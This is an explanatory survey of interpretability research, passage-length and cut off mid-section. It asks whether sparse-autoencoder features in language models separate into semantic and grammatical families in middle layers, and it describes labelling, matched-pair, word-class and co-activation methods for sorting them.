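# Semantic and grammatical features in the middle layers of language models

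## What semantic and grammatical features are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. To make each prediction, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each list as the sum of a few components from a large dictionary. These components are called features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. Semantic features respond to the content of a text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or brain science, while grammatical features respond to how its sentences are built, such as a verb ending in "-ing".

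One claim in interpretability, the study of how language models work internally, is that semantic and grammatical features form distinct families and are most clearly separated in the middle layers, roughly the central third to half of the model. The claim is unsettled, partly because "semantic", "grammatical" and "distinct" can each mean several things.

### Layers, neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each part takes a linear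 projection of the vector as input and adds its output back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

Information in the residual stream therefore persists until a later layer deletes it. A token's word class could stay in the vector throughout the middle layers even if nothing there uses it. The individual coordinates of the stream also have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The natural things to look for are directions, or sets of directions called subspaces.

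Neurons stand out as units within the MLPs because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. They are hard to sort into families because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

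A common explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more than two by using directions that were not all at right angles. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature also registers as faint activity in its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise, so the benefit of storing more features outweighs the interference.

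Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69, so training will favour the mixed neuron. Whatever causes the mixing in a given model, neurons are poor units for telling meaning from grammar, which is why much of the work on the question uses SAEs.

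### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has one hidden layer, usually far wider than its input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation comes to three lines:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first line, the encoder, computes how active feature i is on the vector x, and the function ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's activity, plus a constant c. Training minimizes the loss, averaged over many tokens. The loss has two terms, neither of which measures meaning or grammar. The first is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with feature activity and so pushes most features to zero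 on most tokens. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three invented features: one for talk of rules, with direction (1, 0), one for plural nouns, with direction (0, 1), and one for past tense, with direction (−0.8, −0.6). The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.5 for each, c is zero, and λ is 1. The token "rules" has the vector (3, 1). The three results before ReLU are 2.5, 0.5 and −3.5, so the activities are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The decoder returns (2.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and the penalty is 3, so the loss is 3.5. A perfect copy, with activities of 3 and 1, would have a higher loss of 4, so the penalty favors understating every activity.

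*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this shrinkage with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary is then trained on the reconstruction error alone. With k = 1 and no biases, the toy dictionary keeps the rules feature at its full value of 3 and returns (3, 0), which omits the plural that was present in the original vector. A dictionary's sparsity can therefore determine whether a weak grammatical signal appears in its description.

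Some SAEs use other sparsity rules. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active features than others. JumpReLU sets a feature's activity to zero when it falls below a threshold learned for that feature during training. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma-3-27B, with 16,384 features per layer, of which only 10 to 20 are active at a time.

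Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. They chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. Dictionaries from a single depth in each model cannot show how features change with depth, so suites that cover every layer are more useful for this report. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents one such suite, with between 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token.

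The vector rebuilt from the features only approximates the original. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original vectors with rebuilt ones, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

A good reconstruction also does not prove that the features are real parts of the model. Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about this. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod illustrates the worry with an analogy. If you printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, you could rebuild many words from shared strips that have nothing to do with what the words mean. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, also describes a defect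 called feature absorption. An SAE that has a feature for the name "Lily" may learn a feature for women's names other than "Lily" instead of one for all women's names, because that keeps fewer features active at once. Similarly, a feature for plural nouns could fail to activate on common plurals that have their own features.

### Two tests for a feature

Features of different kinds can be active on the same word. Grindrod looked up the token "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, using the features that Bricken and colleagues had extracted from their one-layer model. Four features were noticeably active. The strongest, at 45% of its maximum, responds to "grow" and its inflections. Another responds to words ending in "-ing". The other two have vaguer labels, one related to the first person and one to verbs of the body. Grindrod says he picked the example because it is tidy, and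 that on most tokens more features are active, some of which are hard to interpret.

One can sort such features by changing a sentence in a controlled way and checking whether the feature stays active. A semantic feature responds to meaning or topic, so it should stay active when the sentence is paraphrased and turn off when the topic changes. A grammatical feature responds to word class, inflection or sentence structure, and should stay active when the topic changes. A surface feature responds to particular tokens, punctuation or formatting. The feature labels Grindrod lists for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, include "instances of the word 'the'" and punctuation that marks dialogue.

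Both tests need matched pairs, which are two texts that share their meaning and differ in form, or the reverse. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) average the vectors of matched sentences in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, and three of their sentences show both kinds of pair. The original sentence is "We must carefully observe the rules". Its paraphrase is "The rules must be followed with care". The third sentence, "We can barely see the stars", has a different meaning but the same part-of-speech template as the original, that is, the same sequence of word classes: pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. Some invented features would behave as follows on the three sentences.

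| Feature responds to | Original | Paraphrase | Structural twin | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a norm | active | active | silent | semantic |
| Adverb between modal and main verb | active | silent | active | grammatical |
| The token "rules" | active | active | silent | surface |
| The token "We" | active | silent | active | surface |
| Any plural noun | active | active | active | disputed |

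The two surface features show that the tests can easily mislead. A feature for the token "rules" gives the same results as a semantic feature because the paraphrase reuses the word, and a feature for "We" passes as grammatical. Changing the words as well solves this problem. If "regulations" replaces "rules", the token feature stops firing, while the feature for obeying a norm should stay active. Translation is a stricter version of the paraphrase test because it changes nearly every token, and Templeton and colleagues report many features that respond to the same concept in several languages.

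Acevedo and colleagues point out that two sentences can share a part-of-speech template but differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words modify "ate", whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot" they modify "twist". A feature that persists across every change of topic within a template may therefore be tracking only word order rather than grammatical structure.

### Cases that resist the division

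The plural-noun feature in the last row of the table passes both tests, and so would many others. Grammar books treat number as inflection, but "star" and "stars" also differ in what they describe, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the difference. Tense is similar. "We observed the rules" and "We saw the stars" have different topics but both use a past-tense verb, and any good paraphrase of either stays in the past. The tags behind the templates of Acevedo and colleagues have separate codes for plural nouns and past-tense verbs, so number and tense count as structure there. That is a choice, since a paraphrase test alone would count them as meaning.

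Negation is an even more awkward case. The standard English tag set classes "not" as an adverb, so "We must not observe the rules" has the same template as "We must carefully observe the rules", even though the first forbids what the second demands. A feature for prohibition would activate on both "We must not observe the rules" and "Observing the rules is forbidden", whereas a feature for the word "not" would activate only on the first. Only the prohibition feature can plausibly be called semantic.

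Semantic roles include the agent, who performs an action, and the patient, who undergoes it. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same words and grammatical structure, but the roles are reversed. "The cat was chased by the dog" has a different structure but the same roles as the first sentence. A feature that marks the agent should therefore mark the dog in both the first and third sentences, and it should also work on other topics, marking the lawyers in "The lawyers sued the banks." Such a feature represents part of a sentence's meaning, though English expresses that part largely through word order.

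Classifying all these borderline cases as grammatical rather than semantic makes the grammatical family much larger, even with the same model and dictionary. Counts from different studies are comparable only if the studies classify such cases the same way.

Linguists disagree about whether grammar and meaning can be cleanly separated even in human language. Generative linguists, following Noam Chomsky, hold that syntax is an autonomous system whose rules do not refer to meaning. Their stock example is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical. Functionalists hold that what speakers need to communicate shapes grammar, so grammar and meaning are, as Acevedo and colleagues summarise the position, strongly entangled. They can point to "She sneezed the napkin off the table". "Sneeze" does not ordinarily take an object, so the sense of making something move has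 to come from the sentence pattern itself. If the functionalists are right, borderline cases should appear throughout language. Results from language models are only indirect evidence in this debate, since a network trained on text may not organise language the way people do.

### Probes, ablation and steering

Probing is one of three techniques that come up throughout the research. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as word class, from a model's activations. Gao and colleagues used about the smallest probe possible. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they fitted the formula σ(w zᵢ + b) to one SAE feature at a time and kept the feature that predicted best. Here zᵢ is the feature's value before the sparsity rule is applied, and σ converts the result to a probability. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information,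 but not whether the model uses it.

Ablation removes something during processing and measures what changes. With an SAE one can set a feature's activity to zero. Without one, a common method is to subtract the part of the vector that lies along a direction d:

x′ = x − (x · d / ‖d‖²) d

The two methods can give different results. In the toy dictionary, the past-tense feature is inactive on "rules", so setting it to zero changes nothing. But removing the component of (3, 1) along that feature's direction gives (0.6, −0.8), which badly damages both the rules signal and the plural signal. This happens because superposition makes feature directions overlap, so harm from an ablation does not by itself show that the model was using the target feature.

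Steering adds a direction d to the residual vector h, giving h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength and negative values suppress the feature. The Qwen Team describes a Qwen3 model that switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. Suppressing one strongly active Chinese-language feature removed the Chinese and kept the English answer. This is evidence that a direction can influence output, but Grindrod notes that visible effects often require activity far above the feature's normal range, and that strong steering can make a model produce nonsense.

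### The claim and three levels of evidence

The claim examined here is that SAE features sort into a semantic and a grammatical family as depth increases, and that the two families are distinct in the middle layers. The evidence for this claim has three levels of strength, which published accounts often fail to distinguish.

The weakest claim is that the middle layers contain both semantic and grammatical information. A probe can establish this, but the claim is easy to satisfy because the residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers wrote until something deletes it.

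A stronger finding is that semantic and grammatical features are separable, so one can remove a sentence's meaning and leave its grammar readable, or the reverse. Giving two features different labels does not show that they are separable, because their directions may overlap, as they do in the toy dictionary.

The strongest reading of the distinction is that the model uses semantic and grammatical features separately, for different jobs. Evidence for this has to come from the model's behaviour. Removing semantic features should damage its handling of meaning but not its grammar, and removing grammatical features should do the reverse. This pattern is called a double dissociation.

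## How a feature is assigned to one family or the other

All three levels of evidence depend on sorting the features first. Dictionaries are far too large to read by hand, so researchers commonly use four procedures that can be run over a whole dictionary. In the first, a language model describes each feature from its strongest examples, and a judge sorts the descriptions. The other three are measuring each feature on matched pairs, checking whether its activity agrees with word classes, and grouping features that tend to be active together. Because these procedures use different evidence, they can put the same feature in different families.

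### Labels from a language model

To label a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and give them to a second language model, which writes a short label such as "musical instruments" or "border". Neuronpedia, an online directory of features, offers such labels for many public dictionaries. A person or another language model then reads the label or the passages and decides which family the feature belongs to.

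In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) told annotators to label a pattern semantic if it depends on what the text says, and syntactic or stylistic if it depends on how the text is written or where the token appears. To decide, annotators imagined rewording the sentence and asked whether it would still belong with the other examples: "If yes, its semantic, if not then syntactic." The instructions list countries, sports teams, medical terms and dates as semantic patterns, and opening quotation marks, capital letters and the first word of a sentence as syntactic ones. A pattern counted only if most of the strongest examples shared it.

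Shafran and colleagues applied this rule to directions in activation space rather than to SAE features. Their method divides the space into regions, each with a centre and ten directions along which the vectors inside it vary. For each direction, they took the 12 passages furthest towards each end. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled the two ends separately, and they checked its answers against those of graduate students. The vectors came from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at about one-third and two-thirds of each model's depth.

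Directions were more often syntactic in narrow regions, such as one built around the token "National", than in broad ones, such as one for film genres. When Shafran and colleagues divided the space more finely, from about 1,000 regions to 32,000, the share of semantic directions rose. The balance between the two families therefore depended partly on a setting the researchers chose. The size of an SAE's dictionary could well have a similar effect.

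The rule has three weaknesses for this question. Its syntactic class includes capital letters, punctuation and position, which this report counts as surface features, so a high share of syntactic patterns need not mean a high share of grammatical ones. It also has no class for disputed cases such as the plural-noun feature, which the quick test would call semantic. Annotators could answer that there was no pattern, but the students and GPT-5-mini rarely did, so nearly everything was assigned to one family or the other. Finally, the annotators only imagine the paraphrase, and nobody runs it through the model to check whether the pattern survives.

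The assignment also depends on which model writes the labels. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* compares labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for almost the same set of features in Gemma-3-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged both sets, sorting the labels into five categories: content, surface form, a particular language, mixed and other. At layer 53, it put 45% of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 labels outside the content category, compared with 30% of the Gemini labels. Because the features barely differed, most of that gap must come from the wording of the labels. The judge's prompt also has no category for grammar, so it is unclear where a label such as "past-tense verbs" belongs.

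### Testing labels in two scripts

That study mainly tested whether a feature with a label about meaning follows the meaning. Serbian is useful for this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Both versions of a sentence have the same language, words and meaning, but the model receives different tokens. The study used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected.

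The first measurement ignores labels and compares the sets of features active on two texts, A and B. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share a meaning but differ in language and alphabet. The overlap between their active features averaged 0.39 across the model's 62 layers and peaked at 0.57, whereas unrelated sentences averaged 0.13. At layer 31 a text had about 22 active features. Two texts with 22 each share 16 features at an overlap of 0.57 and five at 0.13. Many features therefore stay active when nearly every token changes, which is hard to explain by surface form.

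Sorting features by their labels worked less well. The study took features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, kept those whose labels described content, and checked whether they were also active on other versions of the sentence. At layer 53, these features were inactive on the English paraphrase 7.3% of the time, on Serbian in Latin script 25.6% of the time, and on Serbian in Cyrillic 34.6% of the time. For example, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

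Part of the gap between English and Serbian comes from the selection, because every feature in the test had already passed in English and Russian. The selection does not explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, because it used neither of them. The study suggests that features work best on the forms a model has seen most in training, and cites an estimate that Serbian usage is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), which also tests SAE features on Serbian, describes the scripts as almost equally common in everyday life. If that were also true of the training text, a difference in frequency could not explain the gap, but neither source measures what Gemma's training data contained.

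A missed sentence can also mean that the label was wrong. The study's author inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but in 42%, the missed sentence did not contain the labelled concept at all. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, where something other than preparedness probably activated it. The sample was small, and the author judged it alone and could see which script had failed. Still, the results point to the procedure's typical error, which is that the judge sorts a whole feature by a label that describes its strongest examples.

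Shafran and colleagues found a related problem on ordinary text. They took 50 activations, looked up the Neuronpedia descriptions of the active SAE features, and had a language model judge whether each description was related to the token and its context. On average, it judged the descriptions of 75% of the active features to be unrelated. Some of those features may be meaningful but badly labelled. The comparison also favours the researchers' own method, since human annotators judged part of its output from nearby examples rather than written descriptions. Even so, counting semantic and grammatical labels may give little information about most of the features active on a given word.

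### Scoring features on matched pairs

Matched pairs replace the imagined paraphrase with a real one. The input is a set of sentences, each with a paraphrase and a structural twin, which keeps the template and changes the topic. Researchers run all three through the model and record how active the feature is on each. A simple score compares two averages:

F = average of |a(original) − a(paraphrase)|

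M = average of |a(original) − a(twin)|

S = (M − F) / (M + F)

Here a is the feature's activity, F is the change in a when only the form changes, and M is the change in a when only the meaning changes. A semantic feature should have a small F and a large M, which gives a score near +1, while a grammatical feature should score near −1.

The original sentence is "The nurse quickly closed the window". Its paraphrase is "The window was shut in a hurry by the nurse", and the sentence with the same grammatical structure but a different meaning is "The farmer slowly painted the fence".

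| Feature responds to | Original | Paraphrase | Twin | F | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing something | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.8 | +0.81 |
| Adverb before a verb | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.2 | −0.86 |
| Past tense | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −1.00 |
| The token "nurse" | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | +1.00 |

The features for closing and for adverbs get sensible scores, but neither has the most extreme score. The highest semantic score goes to the feature for the token "nurse", which passes as semantic just as the feature for "rules" did. The most extreme grammatical score goes to the past-tense feature, whose total change is only 0.2. Dividing by such a small number inflates the score.

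Both problems have partial remedies. One can add a paraphrase without the word, such as "A member of the nursing staff hurriedly shut the window". The token feature does not activate on this sentence, so its average F rises to 2.5 and its score falls to (5 − 2.5) / 7.5, or +0.33. For features like past tense, one can require a minimum total change and leave any that fall below it unclassified. This is more honest than forcing a choice, but it also removes the borderline features on which the size of the grammatical family depends.

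Surface features have an advantage in this kind of ranking because a token is either present or absent, so a feature that responds to it can switch on and off cleanly, while a topic comes in degrees. An exploratory, unreviewed series of posts on the forum LessWrong reports that in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, the most selective individual features followed surface form, but the activity of all the features together grouped texts by meaning.

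The two observations are compatible. Suppose a topic activates ten features, each of which is also active on a third of all unrelated sentences. None of the ten is selective enough to rank highly. But if they are independent of one another, the probability that an unrelated sentence activates all ten is (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000, so the group identifies the topic. Anyone who looks only at the top of the ranking would conclude that the dictionary contains little beyond punctuation and particular words.

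Comparing whole sets of features avoids this problem, and the Serbian study does so for several kinds of matched pair. In Gemma-3-27B, the average overlap was 0.73 between versions of a Serbian sentence that differed only in script. The overlap was 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same alphabet. The order was the same in Llama-3.1-8B, with a different kind of SAE, but the values were lower, with an overlap of 0.48 when only the script changed.

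However, these pairs test only half of the division. The study's unrelated sentences match the originals in language, script and approximate length, but not in grammatical structure, so the study cannot show whether a separate set of features persists when the topic changes and the grammar stays the same.

Its translations also preserve some grammar along with meaning. Claude was instructed to keep past tense, the strength of modal verbs, and grammatical gender. A feature for past tense, one of the borderline cases, could therefore be active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase and add to the overlap of 0.39.

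The assignment also depends on which token is measured. The study records features only at the last token of each text, which in written prose is usually a full stop. By then the model can have gathered information about the whole sentence, which suits a test of meaning. But this excludes any feature that is active only on a verb in the middle, even if the feature is grammatical. Averaging over all the tokens would include it, but the study found that this gave erratic results from layer to layer.

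### Agreement with word classes

If meaning is spread over groups of features, grammar may be too. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, tested this with word classes, which linguists have already annotated by hand. They used the GUM corpus, which contains 14,353 English sentences from sources such as news, academic writing and social media. Each of its 252,284 tokens has one of 17 tags, such as noun, determiner or punctuation. They ran the text through Llama-3-8B and recorded the SAE features at layer 30, near the end of the model. The SAE has 131,072 features, nearly all of which were active at least once.

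A probe was first trained for each word class to separate its tokens from all the others. The training penalised large weights so that most features received a weight of zero. The features were then ranked by how strongly they counted in favour of the class, and added to a group in that order until at least one feature in the group was active on 95% of the class's tokens. The size of the group gives an idea of whether a class has one feature or many.

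| Word class | Features needed to cover 95% of tokens | Weight of the strongest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or") | 4 | 4.3 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 11 | 5.5 |
| Pronouns | 20 | 2.7 |
| Verbs | 52 | 2.2 |
| Proper nouns | 60 | 0.77 |
| Adverbs | 72 | 0.73 |
| Adjectives | 81 | 0.80 |

Every class in the table needs more than one feature. Determiners and coordinating conjunctions come closest to needing only one, since a single feature dominates each of their probes, while adjectives and adverbs have no dominant feature. Bondielli and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the model has a compact concept of "determiner" and only a diffuse concept of "adjective". English has few determiners, so a handful of features that each respond to one word can cover the whole class without any of them representing the class as such.

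The groups for the 17 classes contain 498 different features, 12% of which belong to more than one class. A classifier that used only these 498 features identified word classes with 87% accuracy, compared with 88% for the full set. Replacing half of the 498 with random features lowered accuracy to 69%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 24%. The selection therefore finds features that carry information about word class.

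Whether those features belong to one class alone is a different matter. On new text from the same corpus, most groups were active on at least 95% of their own class, but they were also active on other classes. Bondielli and colleagues measure this with a distinctiveness score:

D(c) = M(c, c) / Σ M(c, c′)

M(c, c′) is the share of tokens in class c on which at least one feature from the group for class c′ is active. The score for class c is M(c, c) divided by the sum of M(c, c′) over all 17 groups. It would be 1 if words in a class activated only their own group, and 1/17, or about 0.06, if they activated all groups equally. The average score was 0.27. For nouns, M(c, c) was 0.949 and the score was 0.336, so a noun activated about 2.8 groups on average, nearly two of them for other classes.

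This is partly because the procedure adds features to a group until they cover the class, without penalizing features that are also active elsewhere. The imbalance was severe on a small set of test sentences such as "I see the dog". The groups detected 94% of the word classes that were present, but only 19% of their activations were correct. Some errors occurred because several features that seemed to mark the pronoun "I" were responding to the first token of the sentence. Putting "1." in front of the sentence moved their activity from the pronoun to the number.

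The probe may also have relied on memorised words, since word class can often be guessed from the word alone. "The" is in practice always a determiner, and "window" is nearly always a noun. To measure the effect of memorisation, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word type a random tag and retrained the probe. It reached 54% accuracy, compared with 88% on the real tags. They conclude that memorisation plays only a minor role, because a probe that relied on word identity alone should do equally well on both.

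Another baseline in the same paper suggests that this conclusion is too strong. A probe on the input embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, also reached 88%. These vectors contain no information about the rest of the sentence, yet the SAE features at layer 30 did no better overall. The two results do not conflict, because embeddings may group similar words together, which would help with real tags but not with random ones. The unprocessed activations at layer 30 reached 92%, so the layer contains some further information that the features did not capture.

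Words that can be either verbs or nouns would make a better test. "Drink" is a verb in "I drink water" and a noun in "I bought a drink". A feature that represents verbs should be active only in the first sentence, while a feature tied to the word "drink" would be active in both. Bondielli and colleagues mention such words as one reason why the verb and noun groups overlap, which suggests that some features in those groups are tied to particular words.

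The procedure can also count semantic features as grammatical. A feature for the names of European cities reliably predicts proper nouns, since nearly every word that activates it is one. The probe would give this feature a high weight, even though it turns off when the topic changes. Some of the 60 features in the proper-noun group may be like this. Agreement with a word class shows that a feature predicts a grammatical category, but not that it represents one.

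### Features that are active together

The fourth procedure starts without labels, pairs or annotations. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, asked whether features fall into natural groups according to which other features are active near them. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2b and recorded about 16,000 SAE features at layer 12, roughly halfway through the model. They divided each document into blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block. They tried several measures of association, and the one that worked best was the phi coefficient:

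φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁• n₀• n•₁ n•₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, n₀₀ is the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ are the numbers with only one of them. The terms under the root are the numbers of blocks with and without each feature. The coefficient is 1 when two features always occur in the same blocks and about 0 when they are unrelated. Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, an algorithm that groups the features so that associations are strong within groups and weak between them.

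With two clusters, one group of features was active mainly on computer code and mathematics, and the other was active on English text. With three, the English group split into one that was most active on short messages and dialogue, including chat logs and parliamentary debates, and one that was most active on scientific papers. The clusters therefore followed the type of text, which involves topic, vocabulary and style together. Li and colleagues did not test whether the clusters separate semantic from grammatical features.

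The block size makes such a separation unlikely. Nearly every 256-token block of English contains a plural noun and a past-tense verb, so grammatical features are active in almost every block. In an invented example, a plural feature is active in 950 of 1,000 blocks and a medical feature in 100, and the medical feature never occurs without the plural one. The φ between them is still only 0.08, while two medical features that are each active in 100 blocks and share 70 of them have a φ of 0.67.

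Two grammatical features can also be strongly associated just because both are absent from computer code. If each is active in 950 blocks and both are absent from the same 35 blocks of code, φ is 0.68, and they would land in the same cluster. That cluster would also contain anything else that occurs throughout English prose but not in code. Counting two features as occurring together only when they are active on the same token would reveal different associations, but Li and colleagues chose longer blocks to find features that belong to the same document. Some researchers use timing differently, training autoencoders on the assumption that meaning changes more slowly from token to token than grammar does.

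Li and colleagues also tested whether features that occur together point in similar directions. They had formed the clusters without using the directions, so a match was not guaranteed. They grouped the features a second time by the angles between their directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than with shuffled labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's cluster from its direction, and it scored 74 standard deviations above the same test on random directions.

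Such large numbers rule out chance, but they do not measure how sharply the clusters are separated, because with thousands of features even a modest tendency can be many standard deviations from zero. Spectral clustering returns as many clusters as the researcher asks for, and it split the same data into three just as readily, so getting two clusters is no evidence that the features come in two families.

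Surface features of words can also affect similarity of direction. In a separate experiment on the early layers of the same model, Li and colleagues looked for parallel relations between words, such as Austria to Vienna and Switzerland to Bern. At first they found mostly noise, because the largest differences between the vectors reflected word length. The relations became much clearer once they removed the irrelevant directions.

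### Comparing the procedures

The procedures can give different results for the same feature, such as one for city names, even when each is applied correctly. The paraphrase rule of Shafran and colleagues lists cities among its semantic examples, so a judge would call the feature semantic. Its score on matched pairs would also be semantic, but the feature would be hard to distinguish from one for a particular name, since a paraphrase normally keeps names unchanged. The word-class procedure could put it in the proper-noun group, and clustering by co-activation might place it with other features common in travel writing.

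| Procedure | What it can show | What it cannot show | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and judge | What a feature's strongest examples have in common | Whether weaker activity follows the same pattern | Sorting the whole feature by its strongest examples |
| Matched pairs | Whether activity survives a measured change of form or meaning | Which family a feature belongs to if it survives both changes | Taking a repeated token for a shared meaning |
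| Word classes | Whether features predict an annotated category | Whether they represent the category or the words in it | Counting features for names or fixed positions as grammar |
| Co-activation | Which features occur in the same stretches of text | Why they occur together | Taking text type for meaning or grammar |

Only matched pairs vary form and meaning separately, so they fit the definitions of the two families most closely. They also take the most work to build, and a study that includes paraphrases but no sentences with the same structure and different meanings doesn't test whether features are grammatical. Labels take much less work to collect and cover whole dictionaries, so they are convenient for counting features. A count based on labels is more credible if the researchers have also tested some of the features on matched pairs.

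All four procedures only measure a feature's activity, so none of them reaches the strongest level of evidence. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that it would take an intervention to find out whether the model uses their 498 features to process grammar.

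## How the mix of features changes with depth

Each sorting procedure works on one layer at a time, so researchers repeat it at many layers of a model to see how the two families change with depth. The results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Three hypotheses

Under the replacement hypothesis, grammatical features dominate the early layers and semantic features dominate the later ones. If it is right, the grammatical share of the dictionary should fall with depth while the semantic share rises, and features for tense or word class should be rare in late layers.

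Under the branching hypothesis, semantic and grammatical features both persist and become more distinct with depth. Deeper layers should therefore have fewer features that respond to both meaning and grammar, the directions of the two kinds should overlap less, and removing one kind should do less damage to the other. The hypothesis does not predict how the share of each kind changes, and the shares could stay level throughout.

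The third possibility is that there is no common trend. The profile would then depend on the model, the language, the phenomena chosen or the measurement, so even careful studies would keep getting different results.

Counting labels cannot detect branching. In a hypothetical dictionary of 100 features, some respond only to meaning, some only to grammar and some to both. A judge who must label each feature either semantic or grammatical splits the features that respond to both evenly between the two labels.

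| Hypothesis | Layer | Meaning only | Grammar only | Both | Labelled semantic | Labelled grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | early | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Replacement | late | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Branching | early | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Branching | late | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The two labels swap shares under replacement. They stay at 50 each under branching, even though the number of mixed features drops from 60 to 10. A study that reports only shares can therefore provide evidence against replacement, but it cannot confirm branching.

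The idea that later features replace earlier ones goes back to a well-known 2019 study by Tenney, Das and Pavlick. They probed BERT, an earlier transformer that processes a whole sentence at once, and found that different layers were most useful for different tasks. The order resembled a traditional language-processing pipeline, with word classes first, then parsing, names, semantic roles and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The probes showed where information becomes easiest to read, so word classes could still remain in the vector long after semantic roles appear.

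### A pipeline of linguistic stages

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest SAE counterpart to this pipeline. It uses one SAE for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and covers 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. The phenomena belong to morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics and pragmatics (how speakers use language, for example to be polite). Each phenomenon has 50 sentences that contain it and 50 edited versions that do not. For example, replacing "is eaten" with "eats" removes the passive.

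Jing and colleagues scored every feature on these pairs with two probabilities and their harmonic mean:

PS = P(active with the phenomenon | inactive without it)

PN = P(inactive without the phenomenon | active with it)

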